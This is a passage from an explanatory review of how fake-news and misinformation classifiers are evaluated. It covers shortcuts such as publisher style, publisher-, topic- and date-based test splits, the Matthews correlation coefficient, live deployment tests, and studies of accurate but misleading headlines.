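Nasir and colleagues also used FA-KES, a dataset of 804 stories about the war in Syria. The replication's accuracy on it was 52.1%, slightly below the 53% from calling every story true. Thibault and colleagues found that keywords and dates predict FA-KES labels no better than chance. So the method that was almost perfect on the dataset with strong shortcuts failed on FA-KES, which lacks them. FA-KES is also more than 50 times smaller, which may account for part of the difference.

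TrollMagnifier, published by Saeed and colleagues in 2022, looks for Reddit accounts that behave like known Russian trolls. It uses six counts as features, such as how often an account replies directly to a troll. Xiao and Mayer reproduced the published results, then examined each feature separately. Only the number of comments on posts that trolls had also commented on consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6, and most of the others did no better than chance. This count will also be high for ordinary users who like the same busy discussions. The data had no timestamps or account names, so Xiao and Mayer couldn't check whether the flagged accounts acted together or whether a person would judge them to be trolls.

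The third study, by Baly and colleagues in 2018, rated 1,066 news websites for factual reporting and political bias, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. It combined the sites' articles with their Wikipedia pages, social media accounts, web addresses and traffic. Xiao and Mayer compared a model using all these features with one using only the articles and Wikipedia pages. The text-only model did about as well on 11 of 12 test sets, and for political bias it did better on five of six. The system was presented as a broad assessment of websites but was in effect a text classifier. Some of the text may also have come close to stating the label, because a Wikipedia page often describes an outlet's reputation directly.

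### Writing style before and after language models

The idea that writing style can reveal lies is older than the use of machine learning to classify news. Forensic psychologists have long used the hypothesis that accounts of real experiences differ in content and quality from invented ones. Stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, had also worked well for identifying authors, and researchers hoped it could identify false news too.

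Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked everything that nine publishers posted on seven days before the 2016 US election, and the team recovered 1,627 of the articles. Three publishers were mainstream, three were strongly partisan on the left and three on the right. The model's features included short sequences of letters and words, readability scores and paragraph length. In the experiments on partisanship and on truth, the team tested the model on publishers it had not trained on, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a house style.

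Classifiers based on writing style distinguished partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 score of 0.78, and satire from real news with 0.81. Left-wing and right-wing articles resembled each other in style more than either resembled the mainstream. But the best F1 score for telling false articles from true ones among the partisan publishers was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 that calling every article fake would have scored. The scores above 0.99 on ISOT may partly reflect publisher style, since every true article in that dataset came from a single publisher.

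Text from language models further weakened the case for using style to detect misleading content. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested Grover, a leading detector of machine-written news at the time. After training on examples, Grover could detect a single machine-written sentence at the end of a human-written article with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 71% when it had to separate true sentences from false ones and a machine had written both. Some of that accuracy came from sentence length, as the false sentences tended to be longer, and on short answers it was 62%.

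In another experiment, they inverted statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting "not" and "no". With two such changes per article, the detector was right 53% of the time. On the machine-written sentences, a volunteer who could only read the text had an F1 score of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could look things up, reached 0.84.

Both findings have become more important as language models have improved. A dishonest writer can now use a language model to rewrite a false story in the style of a reputable newspaper. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) reports that such rewriting severely reduces the performance of existing detectors, and *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) puts the largest fall in F1 at 38%. According to *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025), recognising machine-written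 text was once a workable way to find generated fake news, but it is no longer adequate because ordinary news organisations now use language models too. Detectors have also marked real news as fake after a language model paraphrased it.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, ran a harsher test on 16 datasets. They used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite true and false items in a chosen style, such as with simple or complex words. They paired each style with one label in the training data and swapped the pairing in the test data. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 7% for a detector built on BERT, and from 80% to 6% for one built on a newer model of the same type. Scores that far below 50% mean that the detectors had learned the wording and little else. These are worst cases, because an attacker would not normally control the training data so completely. The accuracy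 of two language models that received only instructions, with no training on these datasets, hardly changed, but it started at 54% and 59%. Both were small models that are now well behind the best.

### Checks that reveal a shortcut

Simple checks would have revealed most of these problems in an afternoon. The simplest is to try predicting the labels without using the meaning of the content. A developer can train one small model on the most frequent words, another on the publisher's name and another on the date, and compare each with random guessing. If one of them comes close to the full classifier, the full classifier's score is not evidence that it judges content. The same applies to any other field in the dataset, such as ISOT's subject field.

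Next, the developer can change the facts in each article and keep the style, as Xiao and Mayer did. The developer should run the classifier on each article before and after the edit and count how often the verdict changes. The verdict should change on many of the falsified articles if the classifier relies on content, but on almost none if it relies on style. The reverse test is to have a language model rewrite each article without changing the facts, in which case the verdict should stay the same. Wan and colleagues used this idea in training by adding paraphrases, factual summaries and emotionally neutral versions of the articles to the training data. This made detectors more robust on all 16 datasets, though it cannot give a model facts it lacks.

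A third check is to remove groups of features, which showed that the website classifier depended on text. This check needs care because features overlap. If accuracy stays the same without the publisher's name, the model may still be identifying the publisher from its bylines and stock phrases. Verma's experiment with 1,000 deleted words shows how much can remain. It is therefore worth testing each group alone as well as removing it.

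Developers should also check for duplicates between the training and test sets, and train the model on only 1% or 2% of the training data to see how well it does. A near-perfect score from a few hundred examples suggests that the model is relying on a superficial cue. Thibault and colleagues recommend reading at least 25 random examples that the model got right and 25 that it got wrong. Anyone who did this with TruthSeeker2023 would probably have noticed the politicians.

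### What a proxy is still good for

Writing style carries some information about whether an article is false. Of the 299 false or partly false articles in Potthast and colleagues' collection, 291 came from the partisan publishers, and the classifier found 89% of partisan articles from publishers that were not in its training data. The team proposed using the classifier as a first filter, followed by closer checks.

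A rough estimate from their figures is that the filter would send reviewers about 1,030 of the 1,627 articles. If it catches false partisan articles as often as other partisan ones, these would include about 260 of the 299 false articles. Reviewers would have 37% fewer articles to read and would miss about one false article in eight, and the share of false articles among those they read would rise from 18% to about 25%. This would help reviewers, but it would not justify hiding articles automatically, because about three quarters of the articles the filter selected would be accurate or pure opinion.

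The estimate also depends on most of the false articles coming from partisan outlets and being written in a partisan style. The Chicago Tribune's story about the "healthy" doctor came from an established newspaper and was presumably written in the style of one, so a filter of this kind would probably have missed it.

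## Testing on publishers, topics and periods the model has not seen

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on shortcuts can look for them one at a time or design a test in which they don't help. If the model may have learned to recognise publishers, the developer can test it on publishers absent from the training data. The developer can do the same for topics, events and years. Scores on these tests are usually lower than the main reported scores, sometimes by a lot.

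### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Most researchers test on a random portion of their articles. Nearly every publisher then has articles in both the training and test sets. Even if a publisher has only ten articles, the chance that all ten land in a 20% test set is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. The classifier is therefore almost never tested on an unfamiliar publisher, and if the labels come from publishers, it can score well by learning which publisher has which label.

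Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured the effect on the 2018 edition of NELA, a series of large collections of articles taken directly from news sites. Each article had its publisher's label, and the two labels were equally common. Their strongest model, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), used both the headline and the article and reached 96.9% accuracy on a random split of the articles. When they split by publisher instead, so that no site was in both the training and test sets, average accuracy fell to 80.4%. The accuracy of a logistic regression that used only headlines fell from 77.5% to 67.2%.

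The team then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that a site's label had nothing to do with its reliability. On a random split, RoBERTa still reached 95.0%. It could only have done this by working out which site an article came from and remembering that site's label. This doesn't prove that the model did the same with the real labels, but it could have got nearly all of its 96.9% that way.

The 80.4% is an average over five different divisions of the sites, and accuracy ranged from below 60% to over 90%. The model did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. Zhou and colleagues expect new unreliable sites to behave differently from old ones, so real performance may be near the bottom of that range. They also point out that a platform can look up already rated sites in a list, so it doesn't need a classifier for them. A classifier trained on publisher labels is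 therefore only useful for unrated sites, which a random split leaves out of the test.

### What to hold out

To split by publisher, developers assign each publisher and all its articles to either training or testing. They have to watch for republished articles, which can put the same text in both sets under different publishers' names. Verhoeven and colleagues traced articles back to their original publishers where they could and removed sites that mostly collect other outlets' stories, such as the Drudge Report.

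To split by date, developers train on articles up to a certain day and test on later ones. Over two days in 2018, more than 60 outlets in NELA published over 100 articles about a trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. A random split could put some of these articles in the training set and others in the test set, so a model could learn about the story in training and recognise it in testing. To measure the effect of time alone, developers should test only on publishers that are also in the training data, since otherwise a drop in performance could come from new publishers.

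An event split holds out every article about one event, usually found by searching for keywords. In a topic split, which is broader, software groups the articles by subject and the developers hold out whole groups. Wan and colleagues tried a harsher version, in which topics that appeared mostly with one label in training appeared mostly with the other in the test. The accuracy of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, fell on 12 of 16 datasets. On one, it fell from 81% to 35%, so the model had learned to treat some topics as signs of falsehood.

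Finally, the developers can train on centrist and right-leaning publishers and test on left-leaning ones, or the reverse. Accuracy should fall if the model has learned the vocabulary of one political camp rather than signs of unreliable reporting.

Each split tests only one kind of change, but a classifier in use faces new publishers, events and topics all at once. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend splitting by site and date together. A single split by publisher is also not enough, because their five site splits gave such different results.

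### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Accuracy is hard to compare across these tests, because the share of unreliable articles can differ from one to the next. Verhoeven and colleagues mainly use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four outcomes into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of misleading items the classifier flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of other items it wrongly flags, and TN the number it correctly leaves unflagged. An MCC of 1 means every answer is right, 0 means the answers are no better than chance, and −1 means every answer is wrong.

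In the earlier example of 100 posts, the classifier flagged 8 of the 10 misleading posts and 4 of the 90 others, which gives:

(8 × 86 − 4 × 2) / √(12 × 10 × 90 × 88) = 680 / 975 ≈ 0.70

The MCC is undefined for a program that never flags anything, because its formula divides zero by zero, but by convention the value is taken to be 0.

If the two classes are the same size and the classifier makes errors equally often in both, the MCC is twice the accuracy minus one. An MCC of 0.46 then corresponds to 73% accuracy, and 0.19 to about 60%. Real test sets seldom meet both conditions, so these conversions are only a guide.

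### Results on misinfo-general

The misinfo-general benchmark combines six editions of NELA, covering 2017 to 2022. Verhoeven and colleagues reduced the original 7.2 million articles to 4.2 million, from 488 publishers, by removing duplicates, scraping errors and articles in other languages. The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check. Publishers in its "questionable source", "conspiracy-pseudoscience" and satire categories count as unreliable, and all others as reliable. The team also masked links, Twitter handles and an outlet's mentions of itself to make the publisher harder to recognise.

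They fine-tuned DeBERTa but kept most of its weights fixed, so training mainly changed the final layers. About 70% of the articles went into training, 10% into a validation set of similar articles, and 20% into the test set. For every split except the COVID-19 one, they repeated the experiment for each year of the data. The table compares the model's MCC on articles like those it trained on with its MCC on the held-out group.

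| Held out of training | MCC on familiar data | MCC on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Random articles | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| The least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| "Conspiracy-pseudoscience" publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
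| "Questionable" publishers | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Even on the random split, the model scores only 0.46, far below what similar models reach on other collections. Most of its errors are unreliable articles classified as reliable. The masking, the variety of publishers and the fixed weights probably all lower the score, since each makes it harder for the model to memorise publishers.

The score fell from 0.48 to 0.37 on unseen publishers, less than the team expected. They suspected that the variety of publishers in the training data had helped, so they tried training on only the most prolific publisher in each Media Bias/Fact Check category. The training sets still contained hundreds of thousands of articles, but the gap between familiar and unseen publishers grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Adding a second and a third publisher per category narrowed it again. A classifier trained on a dataset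 like ISOT, where all the real articles come from Reuters, would therefore probably score much lower on unseen publishers than on ISOT's own test articles.

Performance also depends on which type of unreliable publisher is held out. Holding out conspiracy and pseudoscience sites made almost no difference, but holding out questionable sources cut the MCC by nearly half. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that conspiracy sites are easy to spot because they write about different subjects, while questionable sources deliberately imitate ordinary news. If so, the classifier transfers worst to unreliable publishers that resemble ordinary news, which are the ones a platform would most want help identifying.

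The largest drop came from holding out right-leaning publishers. In this collection, unreliable publishers are far more common on the right, so a model trained without the right has probably seen fewer kinds of unreliable publisher. But the model still did worse on right-leaning publishers when its training data included them. The team estimated how often the model agrees with the label for a typical publisher of each kind. For reliable publishers, it agreed 93% of the time in the centre, 86% on the left and 79% on the right. For unreliable ones, it agreed 46% of the time in the centre and on the left, and 31% on the right. A platform using this model would wrongly flag about 21% of articles from a typical reliable right-leaning outlet, compared with 7% for a centrist one, and would also miss more articles from unreliable outlets on the right.

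Satire had the lowest figures, 7% on the left and 14% on the right, so the model classified most satirical articles as reliable news. Some of these classifications are errors only according to the labels, because satire that readers recognise doesn't mislead them.

### How much depends on recognising the publisher

Verhoeven and colleagues tested their masking by training the same kind of model to name each article's publisher. The model had an MCC of 0.18 and did much better than chance only for the most prolific publishers. They conclude that recognising publishers can't entirely explain the scores on reliability.

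Differences between the two experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with the 95% that RoBERTa reached on shuffled labels. Zhou and colleagues didn't mask the text in the same way and trained the model more heavily, while Verhoeven and colleagues fixed most of the weights. Naming one publisher out of hundreds is also much harder than placing an article in one of two groups, which a model could do by recognising types of publisher that it can't tell apart individually. The 0.18 result is good evidence that the model hasn't memorised most publishers, but weaker evidence that it judges content.

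In another experiment, the team trained the model on the 2021 data 15 times, leaving each publisher out of five of the runs. For most publishers, it made little difference whether their own articles were in the training data. The exceptions were mainly large outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable, including the BBC and CBS News, for which the model's confidence was markedly lower when their articles were left out. More generally, a tenfold increase in the number of training articles from a publisher nearly doubled the odds of a correct classification.

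### What a publisher label cannot test

The test set of misinfo-general also uses publisher labels, so the benchmark measures how well a model trained on some publishers can predict the reputation of others, which is a different task from judging a single article.

The MCC rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46, on articles about COVID-19, which the model had not trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues think that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else. But the label of a COVID-19 article didn't depend on what it said about the disease, so the model could classify it correctly without knowing anything about COVID-19. The test was also easier than a real epidemic, because the training data included articles on other subjects from 2020 to 2022. The result is therefore no reason to expect that a classifier would recognise false claims about a new disease.

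The results on time need the same caution. Models trained on 2020 articles scored 0.47 on that year and 0.45 on 2022, and most of the drop in scores in the table comes from pairs of years that are far apart or share few publishers. Every model that had not trained on 2017 scored between 0.26 and 0.34 on that year. Zhou and colleagues also found no clear decline when they tested models trained on 2018 articles on each month of 2019. One would expect this if the models rely on style, because an outlet's style and reputation change slowly. A model that judged claims would probably lose accuracy faster, because new evidence changes which claims are false and, as Yee argues, the standards themselves shift.

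Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They assume that if a change hurts a model's performance on publisher labels, it would also hurt its performance on article labels. That seems reasonable for a switch from left-leaning to right-leaning publishers, but much less so for a new event. To check how well the two kinds of label agree, they read 157 articles and judged whether each one, on its own, broke the norms of journalism. They judged 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible, and 26 of those came from questionable or conspiracy publishers. This supports the ranking of publishers, but the sample is small and they did not use it to score the model.

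To test whether a model can judge articles, people must label each article, and the misleading and sound articles must come from the same publishers. Suppose 50 publishers each contribute 20 misleading and 20 sound articles. A model that can only recognise publishers will flag the same share of both kinds. TP × TN then equals FP × FN, so the MCC is 0 no matter how well the model recognises the publishers.

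The misleading and sound articles should also cover the same subjects. In the 157 articles, the misinformation from conspiracy sites was almost entirely on the topics for which Media Bias/Fact Check discredits them. If the misleading examples were a site's vaccine stories and the sound ones its sports reports, a model could succeed by recognising vaccine stories. Some researchers avoid this by paying people to rewrite true articles as false ones, but Verhoeven and colleagues warn that a model can then learn to distinguish the rewriters' style from the original writers'.

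Such a test should also hold out publishers and dates. The 706 political articles that Park's team labelled by hand come fairly close to meeting these conditions, because many of the publishers have both true and false articles. But the articles cover only ten days in 2018, and nearly three quarters are true.

### Tests in real time

The most realistic test is to freeze the model, run it on new material as it appears, and have people check a sample of the results. Few of the methods in Xiao and Mayer's review were tested this way. *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (Hounsel, Holland and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test for a classifier of whole websites. Instead of the text of the articles, the classifier uses 33 features, such as whether the domain name contains a word like "herald", which company registered the domain, and how many sites share its security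 certificate. Most of these are available before a site publishes anything.

The team trained the classifier on about 550 disinformation sites, 550 real news sites and 550 other sites. On this collection, it had about a 95% chance of giving a random disinformation site a higher disinformation score than a random site of another kind.

Hounsel and colleagues then ran the system for five days on 1,326,151 websites, which they found through new domain registrations, new security certificates, Twitter and Reddit. From each predicted category, they hand-labelled 100 sites that had appeared on Twitter. Only about five of the 100 sites flagged as disinformation were correctly classified, a precision of 0.05. They still think the system could plausibly be used, because a person could quickly discard the false alarms and the trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. They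 note that a similar system by Chen and Freire, which used article text and page code, also did much worse in a live trial than on historical data.

They suggest three reasons for the fall. Disinformation sites are rare among all websites, the features of such sites may have changed since the team collected the training data, and the model may have learned to recognise sites that had shut down.

The rarity of disinformation sites could by itself produce most of the drop. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of disinformation sites and wrongly flags 5% of others. If a third of the sites are disinformation, as in the training collection, 90% of its flags are correct. If three sites in every 1,000 are disinformation, it catches about three and wrongly flags about 50, so precision is 5%. The MCC falls from 0.85 to 0.21, even though recall and the false positive rate have not changed. Comparing those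 two rates across the two settings would therefore show whether the model itself has transferred badly. Recall is harder to measure in real time, because somebody has to search the unflagged sites for the ones the classifier missed.

### Methods meant to improve transfer

The most direct way to keep a model from becoming outdated is to keep retraining it. *Temporal Generalization* (2025), a study of machine learning in general, compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and the gap between them widens over time. *Variety Is the Spice of Life* (2025), which studies misinformation detection, gives every training article a date and has the model classify later ones. But both approaches need a steady supply of new labels, and labels are scarcest when a story is new.

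Test-time training is meant to adapt a model to new items without labels for them. Developers give the model a second task that needs no labels, and keep training it on that task with the new items before it classifies them. *T³SVFND* (2025) applies this to short videos about emergencies, using their text, images and sound. This can help a model adjust to new vocabulary or images, but the model can't learn from unlabelled videos which of the new claims are false.

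Other researchers use large language models, which are trained on far more kinds of text than any labelled collection contains. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (2026) describes DAUD, a system that uses a language model to extract the meaning of news and of users' reactions to it. DAUD outperformed earlier methods on subject areas that were absent from training.

*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) looks for a direction in language models' internal activations that separates true claims from false ones. A direction that represented falsehood in general should work equally well on any dataset, but the results depended on which dataset supplied the labels. Directions derived from LIAR or FACTORS worked fairly well, losing 5% to 10% of their accuracy on the other dataset. When the direction came from AVERITEC, whose claims depend on retrieved documents, some models lost up to 20%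 on FACTORS.

*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) trains on two datasets at a time and tests on a third. Its system, DelSA, takes the timing of events into account when selecting evidence. DelSA did better than the other methods compared when tested on GossipCop and ChronoFake, and slightly worse than one of them on PolitiFact.

Holding out a whole dataset is a demanding test because the publishers, topics and labelling methods can all change together, which makes a good or bad result hard to explain. The held-out dataset can also have its own shortcuts. On FakeNewsNet, which consists of GossipCop and PolitiFact, Zhou and colleagues found that a logistic regression given only the headlines was about 78% accurate, against 81% for a BERT model that used the articles as well. They also found that the words pointing most strongly to "unreliable" were mainly celebrities' names.

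Verhoeven and colleagues also tried language models without any fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, had an MCC of 0.25. On a subset of 28,000 articles, two reasoning models from 2025 did better than the fine-tuned DeBERTa, which had an MCC of 0.41. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 0.46 and DeepSeek's model had 0.52. Nearly all the improvement was on unreliable articles. But these models had probably learned about the publishers and events in the benchmark before the test. Their written reasoning often mentioned the reputation of the outlets and people that an article quoted. This knowledge is useful to a platform, but it means the articles were not really unseen, and the models may score lower on publishers that appeared after their training.

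### A 98% result from October 2026

High scores on familiar data still attract attention. On October 20, the journal publisher Inderscience announced in a press release, *Research pick* (2026), a system that had detected fake news with over 98% accuracy on two datasets. The underlying paper is *Automatic fake news detection using an optimised transformer with deer hunting optimisation algorithm*, by Y. D. Jonnala and J. S. Devi, in the *International Journal of Information and Computer Security*. The transformer is the same general type of model as BERT. The deer hunting algorithm, which imitates how hunters track prey, searches for the settings that make the model work best.

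Inderscience says the figure means that the system misses only one or two fake items in every 100. But accuracy counts both kinds of error, so those mistakes could equally be true stories that the system called fake. The press release does not identify the datasets or describe how the researchers split them. Without that information, 98% is hard to interpret, because Verma's simple word-counting model scored slightly higher on ISOT. Automatic tuning also makes a separate test set more important, because a search through many settings can find ones that happen to suit the test articles.

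The researchers also removed web addresses, punctuation and common words before training. Many standard lists of common words include "not". If the researchers used one of these lists, the model would receive both "the vaccine killed him" and "the vaccine has not killed him" as "vaccine killed" and could not tell the claim from its denial.

A month later, *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News* (Gautam, 2026) reported 79% accuracy on WELFake, a collection of 72,095 items, about half of them fake. The system has a similar design, combining the older language model GPT-2 with two search algorithms. The 19-point difference doesn't show that the first system is better, because the datasets may differ in difficulty by more than that. The same RoBERTa model lost almost 17 points when Zhou and colleagues changed only the split between training and test data.

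Jonnala and Devi have not yet tested their system on real social media posts. Inderscience describes that test as the next step, to see whether the system can distinguish deceptive posts from legitimate reporting that closely resembles them.

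## Detecting content that misleads without false statements

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from labels for falsehood or for a publisher's reputation. With either kind of label, an accurate headline from a reputable newspaper counts as acceptable even if it misleads. One example is the Chicago Tribune's headline about the "healthy" doctor. The Facebook study that made it well known also gives an idea of how much a platform misses by ignoring such headlines.

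### Measuring how headlines change intentions

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published that study in *Science* in May 2024. They reasoned that a story has a widespread effect only if many people see it and it changes what those people do. So they estimated both for the vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.

Researchers began with randomised experiments on 18,725 people. They showed participants headlines from a pool of 130 vaccine-related stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known misinformation, and measured participants' intentions to get vaccinated. Because the headlines were assigned at random, differences in intentions between groups can be attributed to the headlines. According to *Study*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, false claims such as that the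 vaccine contains microchips lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points.

A separate group of people rated the headlines on attributes such as plausibility and political leaning. MIT Sloan reports that the attribute that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. Headlines that suggested harm lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated, whether or not the headlines were true.

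The researchers then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links, about a hundred times as many as the experiments covered. Finally, they weighted each prediction by how many of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users had seen the link.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%, and lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points, 46 times as much. Flagged links had a larger effect per view but received far fewer views.

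Roughly, 8.7 million views spread over 233 million users is 0.037 views each, which comes to about 0.056 points at 1.5 points per view. If the unflagged stories were at most as persuasive per view, they would have needed at least 350 million views to produce a fall of 2.28 points. This fits CIDRAP's description of hundreds of millions of views.

Publisher ratings would have caught little of this content. Sites with low credibility ratings received 5.1% of the views, so a classifier that had learned those ratings perfectly would have passed the stories that drew the other 95%, whatever they implied.

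The estimate depends on predictions for thousands of headlines that nobody tested in an experiment. Neither MIT Sloan's announcement nor Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives the most useful figure for judging those predictions, their accuracy on held-out headlines. Random errors would largely cancel out over so many links, though less so for the few with very large audiences, such as the Tribune story, which accounted for 2% of all views. A systematic error would matter more, but it would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the model had predicted twice the true effect for every unflagged story, the ratio would still be 23 to 1.

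The estimate also simply adds up the effects of many views. If each further headline moves a person less than the one before, this overstates the effect of the unflagged stories, which people saw often, more than that of the flagged ones, which most people never saw. For this reason, the ratio of 46 is more likely to be too high than too low.

The larger limitation for building a detector is that the study predicts persuasion, not whether a headline misleads. An accurate headline about a real side effect would get a high score, and a false headline that made the vaccine look safer than it is would get a low one. The unflagged links can fairly be called vaccine-sceptical, but nobody established that each of them was misleading. The same experiments could be used to detect misleading headlines if researchers measured participants' beliefs about the vaccine instead of their intentions and trained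 a model to predict how many people each headline misinforms. The labels would then come from readers' measured beliefs, which a fact-checker or a crowd can only guess at.

### Stories that circulate with unreliable ones

Allen, Watts and Rand needed Facebook's viewing data and thousands of survey participants. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, used data that is easier to collect: what else people share. They reason that an accurate story may be used to support a misleading narrative if the people who share it also share a lot of fake news.

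A Washington Post headline from November 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths", was true but can suggest that the vaccine doesn't work. Suppose 80% of people are vaccinated and vaccination cuts the risk of dying by 70%. For every 20 deaths among the unvaccinated there would be 24 among the vaccinated, so vaccinated people would make up 55% of deaths even though the vaccine prevented most deaths among them. The Post later changed the headline.

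Goel's team used posts from a panel of 1.6 million American Twitter users whose accounts earlier researchers had matched to voter records. They kept the roughly 420,000 news links that at least 20 panel members had shared between May 2018 and November 2021. About 24,000 of these links led to 276 sites that, according to NewsGuard, regularly publish false content.

The team paired each article from these sites with each article from a reliable outlet and counted the users who had shared both. Popular articles have many sharers in common by chance, so the team compared the count with the number expected from each article's popularity. Ten common sharers are strong evidence of a connection if 20 or 30 people shared each article, and much weaker evidence if 200 or 300 did. A mainstream article counted as "co-shared" if one of its pairs scored in the top 1%, and about 91,000 articles did. The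 control group consisted of about 51,000 articles from the same outlets that had no pair in the top 5%.

To compare the two groups, the team used software that reduces sentences to statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". They collected the statements that recurred in fake news articles and those that appeared in about 24,000 claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and called them potentially misleading narratives. Co-shared mainstream articles contained on average 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 in the control group.

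Some overlap is inevitable because the library has more than 27,000 narratives and all news reports share some language, so the team treats 0.58 as the background level. Politics could also explain part of the difference, since right-leaning articles contained more of the narratives. After the team adjusted for the partisanship of each article's audience, the odds that a co-shared article contained at least one narrative were still 1.24 times those of a control article.

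The difference between these large groups is real, but it helps little in judging any single article. If 40% of control articles contained such a narrative, an odds ratio of 1.24 would mean that about 45% of co-shared articles did. The co-shared group also includes nearly a quarter of the roughly 395,000 mainstream articles in the data, far too many for a platform to treat as suspect.

The team's close reading of examples is more informative. Nine co-shared articles from liberal outlets contained a narrative about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had clickbait headlines, such as The Hill's "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant", which doesn't mention unvaccinated people. Two were old stories that users had revived, including a 2017 NPR report about polio vaccines. The other four weren't used in an obviously misleading way.

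In a second set, on voter fraud, the team found 11 articles that could support the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. Six reported real or alleged individual cases. One person shared a report about a West Virginia mail carrier who had pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud, and mocked the idea that such things never happen. Individual cases, even genuine ones, don't show that fraud happened on a national scale.

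People can share an article without endorsing it, so the team also had three people read 100 tweets in which users with a history of sharing fake news linked to a trustworthy source. Only three of the tweets struck at least two readers as criticism of the article or its outlet.

The method depends on a list of known unreliable sites. It will miss a misleading story whose audience gets its false information from sites that NewsGuard hasn't rated, or from posts with no links. Like the network-level methods, it works only after a story has spread, and its results don't show whether a story misled people or only interested those who were already misled. It could sensibly be used to give reviewers a list of mainstream headlines that are especially popular among people who share fake news on the same subject.

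### Headlines judged against their articles

People often share a link after reading only its headline. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* reports an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, in which users had shared 75% of the news links without clicking on them. A headline that gives a different impression from its article therefore misleads many people who will never read the text that would correct it.

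*Exploring the Potential of the Large Language Models* (Rony, Haque and colleagues, 2024) describes a small test of whether language models can detect misleading headlines. Three annotators read 60 articles on health, science and business from reliable and unreliable outlets. One article, headlined "Hot tea linked to increased risk of esophageal cancer", attributed the risk to any very hot drink, so a reader who saw only the headline might switch to equally hot coffee. The team counted a headline as misleading if at least one annotator thought so, which gave 37 misleading headlines and 23 others. They gave each headline and its article to three language models.

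The paper reports 88% accuracy for its best model, ChatGPT-4, but its own breakdown of the answers gives a lower figure. The model was right about 22 of the 23 headlines that no annotator considered misleading and 15 of the 18 that all three did. It called only 5 of the 19 disputed headlines misleading. If all the disputed headlines count as misleading, the model was right about 42 of 60, or 70%. The 88% seems to come from a different set of labels with only 26 misleading headlines. A newer, better model would have the same difficulty with the disputed headlines, because the right answer depends on how many readers a headline must mislead to count as misleading.

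In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test from news previews, the headline and picture that people see in a feed. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, each described what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the whole article. Each model then judged whether the preview left out something that changed the apparent nature, cause or emotional weight of the event. The team kept only the previews on which both models agreed, 6,000 in all, half of them labelled misleading. Three people checked the 1,000 test examples and found more than 94% of the labels correct.

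The team then tested models that received the preview and the article together. Three of the rows below show the same small model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on the labels alone, and after fine-tuning on labels with written explanations. The last row shows a model with about 30 times as many weights and no fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no fine-tuning | 68% | 89% | 42% |
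| Fine-tuned on labels | 84% | 91% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned on labels and explanations | 86% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no fine-tuning | 86% | 96% | 76% |

The untrained small model missed more than half of the misleading previews, and training it on 5,000 labelled examples raised its accuracy by 16 points. This is good evidence that supervised learning can detect misleading previews when the article is available. Adding explanations to the training made the model catch more misleading previews but also flag more sound ones, so whether it was an improvement depends on whether missing a misleading preview is worse than flagging a sound one.

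Li's team had a language model sort the misleading test examples by cause, and in 67% of them the preview lacked background or conditions that the article supplied. Their results only weakly support their claim that pictures are essential for detection. Removing the picture lowered recall from 88% to 82%, but the F1 score for misleading previews stayed at 0.86.

In another experiment, the team asked models to rewrite misleading headlines. Given only the information that the headline was misleading, a model fixed the problem in 17% of its rewrites. Given a reference explanation of what was missing, untrained models succeeded 86% of the time on average. A platform that wants to correct a headline, or explain to an editor why it flagged one, therefore needs a classifier that explains what the headline leaves out as well as labeling it misleading.

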